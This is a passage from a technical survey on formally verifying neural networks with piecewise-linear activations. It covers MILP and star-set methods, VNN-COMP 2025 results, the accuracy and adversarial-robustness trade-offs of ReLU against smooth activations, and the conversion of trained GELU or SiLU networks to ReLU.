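Exactly one δᵢ equals 1, and the second line sets every other zᵢ to zero, so y follows the chosen segment. When the solver lets the δᵢ take fractional values, (z, y) becomes a weighted average of points on the graph. An average of hard-tanh values cannot exceed 1, so the property from the earlier example needs no branching. The drawback is that every neuron whose range spans all K segments needs K binary variables and K continuous ones.

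Bounds can be tighter still if the encoding includes the neuron's individual inputs as well as their weighted sum. Take y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with both inputs between −1 and 1. At the corner x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, the true output is 0, but the triangle for z = x₁ + x₂ allows any output up to 1. The inequality y ≤ 1 + x₂ holds everywhere in the box and removes this error, and y ≤ 1 + x₁ does the same at the corner x₁ = −1, x₂ = 1.

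Anh-Nguyen and Huchette (2022), in *Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization*, derive all the inequalities of this kind for what they call staircase functions. These are piecewise-linear functions, possibly with jumps, in which every piece has slope 0 or one fixed slope s. Examples include ReLU, hard-tanh, hard-sigmoid and the step functions in networks that store values in a few bits. Their formulation has one binary variable per piece and no extra continuous variables, and it gives the tightest linear relaxation possible for a single neuron. But its size is a problem, because the number of inequalities for a ReLU neuron doubles with every input that has a non-zero weight.

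The solver therefore starts with a few inequalities, solves the relaxation, searches for an inequality that the solution violates, adds it, and solves again. The search is a linear program, and a single step of the standard simplex method can take on the order of n²k² operations for n inputs and k pieces. Anh-Nguyen and Huchette's algorithm takes on the order of n log n + max(k, n) operations for the whole search. A many-segment fit to GELU has too many different slopes to be a staircase function, but Anh-Nguyen and Huchette extend the method to general piecewise-linear activations by using the staircase algorithm as a building block. In their experiments, which used quantized networks, the formulation reduced exact verification time. It can reduce the number of combinations the solver has to visit, but the worst case is still kᴺ.

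### Splitting sets instead of adding binary variables

A verifier can also follow the set of possible values through the network and cut it wherever an activation changes segment. In *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation*, Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023) show how to do this for leaky ReLU, hard-tanh, hard-sigmoid and the unit step, representing each set as a star set. A star set consists of a centre c, a list of direction vectors v₁, …, vₘ, and a polyhedron P of allowed coefficients. It contains every point c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ whose coefficients lie in P.

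To apply an affine layer, the verifier only has to transform the star's centre and directions, and P does not change. At a hard-tanh neuron, it splits the star into the parts with z < −1, −1 ≤ z ≤ 1 and z > 1 by adding inequalities to P. It sets the neuron's coordinate to −1 in the first part, leaves it unchanged in the second, and sets it to 1 in the third. It then discards any empty parts and processes the remaining stars at the next neuron. After the last layer, the property holds if no star overlaps the forbidden outputs. If one does, the verifier can trace the overlap back to the inputs that cause it.

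Antal, Ábrahám and Masara (2025), in *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions*, extend the method to any activation with finitely many linear pieces. The extended method can handle activations with jumps, which a sum of ReLUs cannot represent because it is always continuous. They also describe a faster, relaxed version that keeps one star throughout and encloses each activation in the smallest convex region containing its graph. This version can prove properties but cannot establish that a violation is real.

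Their timings show how quickly the number of stars can grow. On a drone controller with hidden layers of 32 and 16 ReLUs, the exact method proved one property in about a minute. With both layers doubled, it took nearly eight minutes, and with both doubled again, it exceeded the 48-hour limit. The relaxed version took under three seconds on each of these networks but proved nothing. On ACAS Xu, the exact method averaged 98 seconds for the easiest of four properties and more than 12 hours for the hardest, where three networks timed out.

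The tests with other activations were much smaller. Checking a thermostat controller with 20 ReLUs and a step function at the output took 32 milliseconds and showed that the controller could leave the heater on in a room already at 22 to 23 degrees. For a sonar classifier with 60 ReLUs and a hard-sigmoid and a step applied to its single output, checking one example took between 4 and 206 seconds when every input could move by 0.01. Both networks use only ReLU in their hidden layers. Antal and colleagues also ran their general algorithm on the ACAS Xu networks, treating each ReLU as an arbitrary piecewise-linear function. It produced the same results as the specialised version in comparable time, although the specialised version was notably faster on some queries. These experiments confirm that the general method works, but they do not measure the solving time for hidden layers with three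 or more segments per neuron.

### What verifiers can handle now

The most systematic evidence on scale comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition that runs verifiers on equally priced cloud machines. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports results for seven tools on 25 benchmarks. Each query has a time limit, such as 20 seconds for small sentence classifiers, 116 seconds for ACAS Xu, and 100 seconds for the larger image classifiers and vision transformers. The table shows the best single-tool result on ten of these benchmarks.

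| Benchmark | Nonlinear operations | Parameters | Queries solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | ReLU | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP, sentence classifiers | ReLU | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CORA, image classifiers | ReLU | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 153 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 | ReLU | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | ReLU | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 |
| VGG-16, image classifier | ReLU, max pooling | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
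| dist-shift, digit classifier | ReLU, sigmoid | 342,000 to 855,000 | 72 of 72 |
| nn4sys, database and video systems | ReLU, sigmoid | 33,000 to 37 million | 194 of 194 |
| ml4acopf, power grid | ReLU, sigmoid, sine, cosine, squares | 4,000 to 680,000 | 63 of 69 |
| ViT, vision transformers | softmax attention | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 of 200 |

The ACAS Xu results show how much solvers have improved, with three tools solving every query within 116 seconds. One of them, nnenum, runs on ordinary processors and uses star sets, as Antal and colleagues did, but combines them with several levels of approximation. The long times in their experiments are therefore not inherent to the representation. The best-performing tools overall now use branch and bound with fast linear bounds computed on graphics processors, rather than a general MILP solver. The winner, α,β-CROWN, still uses a MILP formulation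 for some smaller networks.

Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. The VGG-16 network has over a hundred times as many parameters as the CORA networks, but the tools solved all of its queries, some of which change only one pixel. The number of neurons the solver has to split within the region matters more. The percentages are also hard to compare because the organisers of several benchmarks removed the easy queries. For the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks, they excluded images that a simple bounding method could verify.

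Tools solved every query on two of the benchmarks with sigmoids by enclosing the smooth curve between linear bounds, without replacing it. A smooth activation therefore does not by itself prevent verification. Attention was harder to handle, and the second-best tool solved only 83 of the 200 vision transformer queries, even though these models have only two or three layers, use batch normalisation in place of layer normalisation, and classify about 60% of unperturbed images correctly. Another benchmark joins an image generator to a network that checks its output. Some of its models are vision transformers, and three tools solved all 21 of its queries, but it has only five inputs, compared with 3,072 for the transformer classifiers.

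A reported proof can be wrong because of a bug or a rounding error. One benchmark consists of 50 queries with deliberately hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found all 50, but NeuralSAT, the runner-up overall, reported 12 of the queries as proved, and CORA, whose developers supplied the benchmark of the same name, reported 18 as proved. The table leaves out NNV, which has a mode with only probabilistic guarantees. NNV reported 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 queries as proved, while α,β-CROWN produced counterexamples for 29, so the two disagree on at least 19.

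### How closely to fit the curve

Dividing the approximation error by four takes about twice as many segments per neuron. For N neurons, this multiplies the number of segment combinations by 2ᴺ, the same factor as adding N ReLU neurons to the network. The solver will not visit every combination, but each reduction in error leaves more of them to rule out.

The VNN-COMP benchmark Relusplitter includes networks rewritten to compute exactly the same function with more ReLUs whose sign the verifier cannot determine in advance, which makes the same properties harder to verify. The best tool solved 78% of a mixture of original and rewritten queries, even though the rewritten ones had three times the original time limit. A surrogate with many segments creates extra splits in a similar way, since most of its breakpoints change the slope only slightly.

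In a GELU network with 100 hidden neurons, a fit with an error of 0.01 needs about seven segments per neuron, which means 600 ReLUs in the sum encoding and up to 3 × 10⁸⁴ combinations. Replacing each GELU with a single ReLU leaves 100 ReLUs and about 10³⁰ combinations, but the activation error can reach 0.17. That error would probably be too large for a proof about the original network, but it does not matter if the designer trains and deploys the network with ReLU.

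One VNN-COMP benchmark applies the coarse approach to the equations of motion of a quadrotor drone. Its designers train a shallow ReLU network to approximate the drone's movement, so the whole stability problem contains only ReLUs. α,β-CROWN solved all 80 queries. The smooth system here is the physical drone, which can't be replaced by its approximation, so applying the proofs to the drone requires a further argument that they carry over from the approximation.

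## Accuracy when training with piecewise-linear activations from the start

A network trained and deployed with piecewise-linear activations may be less accurate than a smooth one. In the best-matched test of small recurrent networks, the average drop in accuracy is close to zero. In small language models, ReLU raises the loss by roughly 0.4% to 1.2%, and in image classifiers that have to resist attacks, it can lower robustness by several percentage points. The comparisons behind these figures vary in quality. Few studies change only the activation and keep the architecture, data and training procedure fixed, as a fair comparison requires.

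### Hard gates in recurrent networks

Much of the evidence on hard-sigmoid and hard-tanh comes from chip designers, who like them because a circuit can compute them with comparisons, shifts and additions. In *Real-Time Recurrent Qubit-State Discrimination on a Heterogeneous AI-Engine-FPGA Accelerator*, Le, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small LSTMs to identify which of three states a superconducting qubit was in from a 704-nanosecond microwave signal. Each LSTM has eight hidden units and reads the signal in 11 steps. The LSTM-heavy version receives 256 raw values per step, and the LSTM-compact version receives two averages. For each of eight qubits, they trained both versions once with hard-sigmoid and hard-tanh and once with true sigmoid and tanh, using one data split and one random seed throughout.

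| Model | Mean accuracy, hard | Mean accuracy, smooth | Smooth minus hard (points) | Range across qubits (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-heavy | 96.48% | 96.51% | +0.03 | −0.11 to +0.29 |
| LSTM-compact | 96.78% | 96.74% | −0.04 | −0.06 to +0.01 |

The only sizeable exception is one qubit, where LSTM-heavy was 0.29 points more accurate with smooth gates. Each test set contains between 14,000 and 15,000 signals, so an accuracy near 95% has a standard error of about 0.18 points. One gap of 0.29 points among 16 comparisons is therefore weak evidence of a real loss of accuracy. The experiment also used a single seed, so it cannot separate the effect of the activation from ordinary variation between training runs.

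Other hardware studies change more than the activation. *DPD-NeuralEngine* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a chip designed to correct a radio amplifier's distortion with a 502-parameter GRU, a recurrent network with two gates per unit, compared with three in an LSTM. In simulations at equal numerical precision, hard-sigmoid and hard-tanh left 1 to 2 decibels less distortion than sigmoid and tanh computed from lookup tables. But the tables are low-precision approximations, so this result does not show that the hard functions outperform exact sigmoid and tanh.

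In *MINIMALIST*, Billaudelle, Kriener and colleagues (2025) trained a simplified GRU to classify handwritten digits from a sequence of pixels and averaged accuracy over ten seeds. The smooth, full-precision network reached 98.1%. Storing weights in two bits and outputs in one bit lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. Switching to a hard-sigmoid gate, rounding the gate value to six bits, and removing a second activation function together lowered it by about another 0.8 points, to 96.9%. The experiment does not show how much each of these three changes contributed.

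In *Energy Efficient LSTM Accelerators for Embedded FPGAs through Parameterised Architecture Design*, Qian, Ling and Schiele (2023) predicted traffic speeds using a 20-unit LSTM with hard gates, which had 78% less squared error than their earlier smooth version. The improvement may come from simulating rounding during training, which they did only for the newer version, rather than from the hard gates. Their hard-sigmoid has a slope of 1/8 between −3 and 3, and is 0 below that range and 1 above it, so it jumps by 0.125 at each end. Verifying the network therefore requires a method that handles jumps, such as the star-set method of Antal and colleagues.

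All these networks are small enough to be candidates for exact verification, but their gated units still compute products, which are not piecewise linear. For one qubit signal, the hard-gated LSTM computes roughly 440 three-segment activations, counting a clamp on the memory cell, and about 260 products. The activations alone require about 880 ReLUs in the sum encoding, nearly three times as many as an ACAS Xu network has. None of these studies measured how also approximating the products would affect accuracy.

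### ReLU in image classifiers and language models

For ReLU, the matched comparisons involve larger networks. *Geometric Monomial (GEM)* (2026) introduces a family of smooth activations and tests them against the standard ones. In ResNet-20, a small image classifier, ReLU was about 0.5% less accurate than GELU on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This comparison is useful for verification because a trained ResNet-20 with ReLU is piecewise linear and, at about 270,000 parameters, smaller than the CIFAR-100 networks in VNN-COMP.

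The same study trained a 12-block transformer whose feedforward layers have no gate. After 5,000 training steps, the average perplexity over several seeds (the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better) was 73.8 for GELU, 77.6 for ReLU and 82.5 for SiLU. ReLU's loss was about 1.2% higher than GELU's. The paper attributes this to the jump in ReLU's gradient at zero, but smoothness alone cannot explain the ranking, because SiLU has no such jump and did worse than ReLU. Some of the differences this early in training may come from how quickly each network learns.

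Most current language models use gated layers such as SwiGLU. Using ReLU in the gate reduces accuracy only slightly. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) uses ReLU gates and describes the benefits of smoother functions such as SiLU as minor but consistent. *Masked Gated Linear Unit* (Tajima, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) tested a gate whose two signals share one weight matrix, in models with 113 million weights. Perplexity was 24.3 with ReLU, 24.0 with GELU and 23.9 with SiLU, a difference in loss of at most 0.5%.

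Gating itself made a larger difference. In the experiments of Tajima and colleagues, an ungated GELU network with the same number of weights had a perplexity of 25.8, so even the ReLU gate beat it by 1.5. The comparison is not quite fair, because the gated networks also learn binary masks and took nearly twice as long to train. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that switching from GELU to SwiGLU in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters made training 1.17 times as compute-efficient. A piecewise-linear network has to give up both the smooth curve and the multiplication. If these results generalise, giving up the smooth curve reduces performance only a little, and giving up the multiplication reduces it more.

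*Training nGPT* (Loshchilov and Ginsburg, 2026) has the clearest data on scale. It compares squared ReLU with SwiGLU at equal parameter counts and equal compute per token. The models combine attention, a recurrent component and many specialised feedforward blocks, only a few of which are active for any token. The smallest model has 1 billion total parameters and was trained on 88 billion tokens, and the largest has 30 billion and was trained on a trillion. SwiGLU's advantage in training loss was 0.42% for the smallest model and 0.99% for the largest, with small reversals in between. Its advantage on validation data rose from 0.38% for the smallest model to 0.94% at 14 billion parameters, then fell to 0.82% at 30 billion, where most of the training text had appeared at least twice.

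Loss falls so slowly with extra training that Loshchilov and Ginsburg estimate a 1% difference in loss could be equivalent to 20–25% of the pretraining time. SwiGLU ran up to 5% slower, which leaves a net gain of 15–20% that laboratories training large models would be reluctant to give up.

However, this comparison provides little evidence about ReLU itself. Squared ReLU is quadratic for positive inputs, so neither network is piecewise linear. The networks also differ in both gating and curvature, either of which could cause the growing gap. Model size and training data increased together, so it is unclear which drives the trend.

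Exact verifiers cannot yet handle these large models. The largest has about 400,000 times as many parameters as the transformer classifiers in VNN-COMP, and the tools could not resolve every query even on those classifiers. The results show how much quality a developer would lose by using piecewise-linear activations if verification ever reached this scale.

### Adversarial training and the gradient of ReLU

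Accuracy on ordinary inputs hides a larger difference that appears when the network has to withstand attacks. Adversarial training looks for parameters θ that minimise

average over (x, y) of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y),

where y is the correct label, δ is a perturbation of the input and L is the loss. Training alternates between two steps. The inner step searches for a harmful δ with the network fixed, and the outer step updates the network on the perturbed input. Activation functions are among the components that strongly affect the outcome, according to a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Adversarial Training*.

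Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, argued that ReLU weakens both the attack and the weight update. Both follow a gradient, and ReLU's derivative jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. A neuron just below zero passes back no gradient, even if a slight change in the input would switch it on. The gradient at the current input therefore poorly predicts the loss a short distance away. As a result, the attack finds weaker perturbations, and the optimiser makes worse updates from those perturbations.

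To test this, Xie and colleagues kept ReLU in the forward pass and changed only the derivative used in the backward pass. They replaced it with the derivative of Parametric Softplus, log(1 + exp(10z))/10, a smooth approximation of ReLU. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a single-step attack that could change each pixel value by up to 4 on a 0–255 scale, and tested it with a 200-step attack of the same size.

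| Forward pass | Backward pass | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | ReLU | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| ReLU | smooth in the attack only | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| ReLU | smooth in the weight updates only | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| ReLU | smooth in both | 68.9% | 36.9% |
| SmoothReLU | its own derivative | 69.4% | 40.3% |
| SiLU | its own derivative | 69.7% | 42.3% |

Like ReLU, SmoothReLU is zero for negative inputs, so its gain cannot come from letting negative signals through. A second experiment supports the gradient argument. The exponential linear unit has a continuous derivative when its parameter is 1, but the derivative has a jump when the parameter is higher. Raising the parameter to 2 lowered robustness by 7.9 points, while the same change in a version that stays smooth lowered it by 0.5. Poor gradients can also weaken the test attack, which would make the ReLU network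 look more robust than it is, so the true gap could be wider.

The fourth row of the table matters most for verification. That network uses ReLU in the forward pass, so it is piecewise linear, yet it was 3.9 points more robust than the network that used ReLU in both passes. Using Parametric Softplus in both passes gave 38.7%, a gain of 5.7 points. The piecewise-linear network keeps more than two thirds of that gain, although it is still much less robust than the SiLU network.

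A larger ReLU network can make up some of the difference. ResNet-152, which has about three times as many layers as ResNet-50, reached 39.4% with ReLU, still below ResNet-50 with SiLU. The extra layers also add neurons for the solver to split, so robustness gained this way may be harder to prove.

The advantage of smooth activations is less consistent on smaller images. When Xie and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Softplus improved robustness by 2.3 points and GELU by 0.7, but SiLU and the exponential linear unit did significantly worse than ReLU. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi et al., 2025) compares ResNet-18 models trained with eleven activations, including hard-tanh, and concludes that ReLU usually performed best. Many alternatives beat ReLU on clean accuracy or robustness, but none beat it on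 both. The comparison relies mainly on a single-step attack, which can miss many adversarial examples, so it is less informative than a test with hundreds of steps.

Researchers designing activations for adversarial training still favour smooth ones. *RCR-AF* (2025) describes ReLU's gradient jump as a source of instability, and *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tunes how sharply a smooth function bends. The tuned function reached 54.8% robust accuracy, compared with 51.7% for GELU, the best standard activation. The best peak second derivative was between 4 and 10, far above GELU's 0.8. Sharper bends bring a smooth function closer to ReLU. For example, a Softplus with a peak second derivative of 7 is never more than 0.025 from ReLU, compared with 0.170 for GELU. The most robust smooth activations may therefore be among the easier ones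 to approximate with piecewise-linear functions.

### The number a verifier's user needs

Accuracy under attack only shows that one attack failed, and a better attack may succeed. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust. For the same test inputs and the same ε,

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ clean accuracy.

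A designer who intends to rely on proofs should compare activations by certified accuracy. Suppose a smooth network classifies 90% of clean images correctly and a verifier can prove 40% robust, while the figures for a ReLU network are 88% and 55%. The smooth network has higher clean accuracy, but the ReLU network has guarantees for 15 more images in every hundred. Accuracy under attack can also mislead, because it is only an upper limit on certified accuracy. The SiLU network's certified accuracy can be no higher than its 42.3% under attack and could be far lower.

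Clean accuracy still matters, since most inputs a network sees in use are not attacks and its certified accuracy cannot exceed its clean accuracy. But the choice of activation affects clean accuracy much less than training for robustness does. Xie and colleagues report that ordinary training gives ResNet-50 a clean accuracy of 76.8%, so adversarial training with ReLU lowers it by 8 points, while the choice between ReLU and SiLU changes it by 0.9 points.

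Certified accuracy depends on training that makes proofs easy. Interval bound propagation, which uses the same interval arithmetic that verifiers apply to find l and u, is at the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026). It encloses a layer's input in a box with centre μ and radius r. An affine layer turns this into a box with

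μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For an increasing activation such as ReLU, sigmoid or tanh, applying the function to both ends of each interval gives the new bounds. Training then minimises the worst loss that the final box allows.

GELU and SiLU need an extra step because they dip below zero before rising. If a pre-activation lies between −2 and 1, GELU is −0.05 and 0.84 at the endpoints but falls to −0.17 between them. The endpoint values alone would give a false lower bound, so the method must also check whether the interval contains the function's minimum. This check is easy, and the method does not require ReLU.

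ReLU does not limit accuracy in principle. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) proves that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region, some ReLU network approximates it as closely as desired and has interval bounds that are nearly as tight as possible. The theorem does not show that training will find such a network or that the network will be small enough to use.

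No study discussed here compares the certified accuracy of ReLU with that of sigmoid or tanh using the same architecture, training method and verifier. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) gives a way to bound ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and arctan networks, which makes a comparison possible, but bounding each kind of network does not isolate the effect of its activation. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (2022) compares four ways of bounding the sigmoid with lines and shows that the choice changes how large a perturbation the verifier can certify for the same network. The paper also notes that ReLU networks have exact methods, which can certify larger perturbations than linear approximation. A ReLU network could therefore have higher certified accuracy just because its verifier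 is better, even if the network itself is no more robust. The higher certified accuracy would still be a real advantage to someone choosing which network to deploy.

A comparison of activations also has to use the same architecture for each. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) trained ReLU networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10, allowing each pixel to change by up to 2 of its 255 levels. Certified accuracy on the training images rose up to seven layers and then fell, and wider networks did better throughout. A study that chose the best architecture separately for each activation would mix the effects of depth and width with that of the activation.

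Simple calculation also leaves open whether hard-tanh or tanh gives tighter bounds, because the answer depends on where training puts the pre-activations. For a pre-activation between 1.5 and 2, hard-tanh always outputs 1, so the uncertainty disappears, while tanh outputs an interval of width 0.06. For a pre-activation between −0.25 and 0.25, hard-tanh keeps the full width of 0.5, while tanh narrows it slightly, to 0.49. Certified training will move the pre-activations to suit whichever function the network uses.

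An experiment with existing tools could settle this. The seven-layer convolutional network common in certified training is small enough for current verifiers. Researchers could train it with ReLU, hard-tanh, tanh and sigmoid at the same ε, with several seeds each, then verify every network with one verifier that supports all four activations, using the same time limit per image. Reporting accuracy under a strong attack alongside certified accuracy would show how much of any difference comes from the network and how much from the verifier.

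## Converting a trained smooth network to ReLU

A designer can convert a trained smooth network to ReLU instead of training a new one. Ehlers suggested this in 2017 but did not try it. Several groups have since converted image classifiers and language models, mostly to reduce the computation needed to run them. After brief further training, the converted networks usually came within one or two points of their original accuracy. Only the simplest became piecewise linear, and none of the groups that swapped activations ran a verifier on the converted networks.

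### Swapping the activation and fine-tuning

The designer first replaces every GELU or SiLU with ReLU and keeps all the weights. This sharply increases the loss because every neuron with a pre-activation near zero now produces a different output. The designer then fine-tunes the network on the original data or similar data, usually at a low learning rate. Finally, the designer compares the converted network with the original on held-out data and keeps training if the converted network still performs worse.

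Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *λ-GELU*, measured the effect of replacing GELU with ReLU without fine-tuning. Accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points on five benchmarks. The largest drop was on CIFAR-100, where a ResNet-18 image classifier went from 74% to 67%. The language model GPT-2 deteriorated so badly that they left it out of their results table.

Fine-tuning can repair most of this damage quickly. In *Bug or Feature²*, Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026) converted three GELU networks and fine-tuned each for one epoch (one pass through the training data). Two of them, a plain feedforward network (multilayer perceptron, or MLP) and a ResNet-18, classify CIFAR-10 images. The third, MaxViT-Tiny, combines convolutions with attention and classifies ImageNet images. The table also gives the accuracy of the same architectures trained with ReLU from the start.

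| Network | GELU | Converted to ReLU | ReLU from the start | Negative pre-activations, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 51.49% | 51.55% | 46.6% | 63.2%, 70.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.03% | 93.05% | 93.8% | 58.3%, 57.7% |
| MaxViT-Tiny | 70.30% | 70.15% | 69.6% | 70.5%, 74.0% |

ResNet-18 lost the most, at 0.98 points, and lost 1.72 points when fine-tuned with NoisyReLU, which adds noise to negative pre-activations during training and is an ordinary ReLU afterwards. It was also the only one of the three networks that would have done better with ReLU from the start. The converted MLP beat its ReLU counterpart by five points, but part of that lead may come from the extra epoch. A fairer test would give the ReLU network an extra epoch too.

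The MLP and the ResNet-18 are piecewise linear after conversion, so an exact verifier could in principle handle them. MaxViT-Tiny is not, because its attention layers still use softmax.

### Why recovery can be fast

Part of the jump is a constant shift, which is easy to undo. ReLU is never below GELU, so the swap raises the average output of every neuron. If a pre-activation has a standard normal distribution, the average rise is

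1/√(2π) − 1/(2√π) ≈ 0.117,

and the change varies around this average with a standard deviation of only about 0.05. The next layer can cancel the average by adjusting its biases, which removes about 85% of the mean squared change. In a layer without biases, the weights have to compensate instead.

The remaining change depends on where the pre-activations lie. Switching from GELU to ReLU changes a neuron's output by only 0.004 at a pre-activation of −3, but by 0.170, the maximum, at −0.75. A network whose pre-activations are mostly well below zero therefore needs little retraining.

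Shvetsov and colleagues argue that ordinary training tends to produce such networks. Take a ReLU network with random initial weights and the squared-error loss L = ½‖f − y‖², where f is the output and y the target. For a fixed input, the layers above a given layer act as a single matrix, so

f = Σⱼ vⱼ ReLU(pⱼ),

where pⱼ is the pre-activation of neuron j in that layer and the vector vⱼ is its effect on the output. For an active neuron i, the gradient is

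∂L/∂pᵢ = Σⱼ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ ReLU(pⱼ) − ⟨vᵢ, y⟩.

The last term averages to zero because the initial weights have mean zero and are independent of the target. In the sum, the term with j = i is ‖vᵢ‖² pᵢ, which is positive, and Shvetsov and colleagues prove that the other terms are at least zero on average. The expected gradient is therefore positive, so gradient descent decreases pᵢ. Intuitively, an untrained neuron adds noise to the output, and reducing its contribution reduces the error.

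The neuron's inputs are outputs of earlier ReLUs, so they cannot be negative. Lowering the pre-activation pᵢ therefore means making the neuron's weights more negative, which lowers its pre-activation on other inputs too. The first layer is an exception because it receives the raw data, which usually has both signs. Most of the drift toward negative pre-activations happens in the first iterations, while the loss is large, and it appears even when the training data is random. In most of the trained networks, between 60% and 80% of the pre-activations were negative.

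The proof covers only ReLU networks at initialisation. For GELU and SiLU networks, the ones people would want to convert, the evidence is experimental and has exceptions. Batch normalisation suppresses the drift by recentring the pre-activations, which is consistent with ResNet-18 losing the most accuracy. MaxViT-Tiny fits the drift explanation less well. With GELU, its weights drifted slightly upwards, yet it converted almost without loss and 70.5% of its pre-activations were negative, so something other than weight drift must have pushed them below zero.

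Another difficulty is that Shvetsov and colleagues count negative pre-activations without measuring how far below zero they are. A neuron at −0.75 and one at −3 count equally, although switching to ReLU changes the first neuron's output about 40 times as much. Distance matters even more for SiLU, where the switch still changes the output by 0.142 at −3.

Pre-activations well below zero would also help a verifier, because it never has to split a neuron that stays inactive throughout the region X. The share of zeros on test data only roughly indicates how many such neurons there are, since a neuron that is inactive on a given image can become active when the pixels change slightly.

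### Conversions of language models

In *MoEfication*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) replaced GELU with ReLU in the language model BERT-Large and continued its pretraining on Wikipedia and a collection of books. The loss was close to the original model's after 400 steps, whereas the full pretraining took about 10,000. Accuracy fell from 93.5% to 93.1% on SST-2 (classifying sentences as positive or negative) and from 85.2% to 84.8% on MNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another).

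Two years later, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023) did the same with 7-billion-parameter models in *ReLU Strikes Back*. They replaced GELU in Falcon 7B and SiLU in Llama 7B with ReLU, then fine-tuned each model on 30 billion tokens of web text. Llama's original training used a trillion tokens, so the conversion took about 3% as much data. Average accuracy on nine tasks fell from 66.8% to 65.2% for Falcon and from 68.4% to 67.1% for Llama. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of this loss may come from the fine-tuning rather than ReLU.

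The effect varied by task, which the averages don't show. Falcon's score on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, stayed at about 40%, but its score on LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, fell from 74.5% to 69.2%. A designer who cares about a particular ability would have to test it separately.

These experiments give mixed support to the explanation based on negative pre-activations. The distribution of pre-activations barely changed during fine-tuning in either model, which suggests that the conversion relied on structure the models already had. However, Falcon had a larger share of negative pre-activations than Llama (94% of its activations were zero after conversion, compared with 62% of Llama's) but lost slightly more accuracy. The two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be conclusive.

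Both groups wanted activations that are exactly zero because the computer can skip the weights that would have multiplied them, which makes the model faster. Conversion reduced the computation per token by 38% for Falcon and 27% for Llama. Shvetsov and colleagues cite later work that raised the share of zero activations to about 90% in LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B.

The converted models are still not piecewise linear, because they keep softmax attention, normalisation and, in Llama, the gate products. Mirzadeh and colleagues also inserted extra ReLUs after the normalisation layers, which created more zeros and reduced the computation further. That would not help a verifier, because the normalisation layers still divide by a varying quantity and the extra ReLUs add cases to check.

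### Preparing for the switch during training

Whoever controls the original training can make the switch to ReLU less abrupt. Pérez-Corral and colleagues use the function zΦ(λz), which is GELU when λ = 1 and approaches ReLU as λ grows. It differs from ReLU by t Φ(−λt), where t = |z|, so the largest gap is 0.170/λ. They train normally for the first quarter of the epochs, letting each layer learn its own λ, and then raise every λ linearly to about 160. At that value, replacing the function with ReLU changes each activation by at most about 0.0011.

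The next table compares this method with a direct swap and with training with ReLU from the start. Adult is a set of census records, Fashion-MNIST contains small images of clothing, and DeiT-Tiny is a small vision transformer.

| Network and data | GELU | Direct swap | Gradual hardening, then swap | ReLU from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, Adult | 85% | 80% | 81% | 86% |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | 86% | 83% | 85% | 86% |
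| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95% | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 74% | 67% | 72% | 73% |
| DeiT-Tiny, TinyImageNet | 71% | 68% | 72% | 71% |

Hardening beats the direct swap in every case, but neither swap was followed by fine-tuning, so the comparison does not show that hardening beats the usual procedure, which includes it. Hardening barely helped on Adult, because it lowered accuracy from 85% to 81% before the swap, which then changed nothing. The CIFAR-100 network still lost two points at the swap, possibly because Pérez-Corral and colleagues made the swap at the epoch with the best validation score, which may have come before λ reached its final value.

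In the last column, training with ReLU from the start did as well as hardening or better on four of the five benchmarks. It is also simpler, so hardening may be unnecessary in those cases. A conversion that kept GELU's quality would be more useful for language models. Without any swap, GPT-2 reached a perplexity of 28.5 with GELU and 30.5 with ReLU on WikiText-2. But the hardened GPT-2 also deteriorated severely when ReLU replaced its activations.

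In *Stochastic activations*, Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025) had more success with language models. They trained gated models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters on 47 billion and 80 billion tokens. In the simplest version, they started with SiLU and switched to ReLU for the last 5%, 10% or 20% of the steps, without resetting the optimiser. The loss spiked at the switch and recovered quickly, but the final model was no better than one trained with ReLU throughout.

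This result looks worse than the recovery of Llama 7B, possibly because there was less fine-tuning. For the smaller model, even 20% of the training is only about 9 billion tokens, while Mirzadeh and colleagues used 30 billion. The learning rate had also fallen far below its peak by then, to a sixtieth of it for the shortest ReLU phase, which limits how much the weights can adapt.

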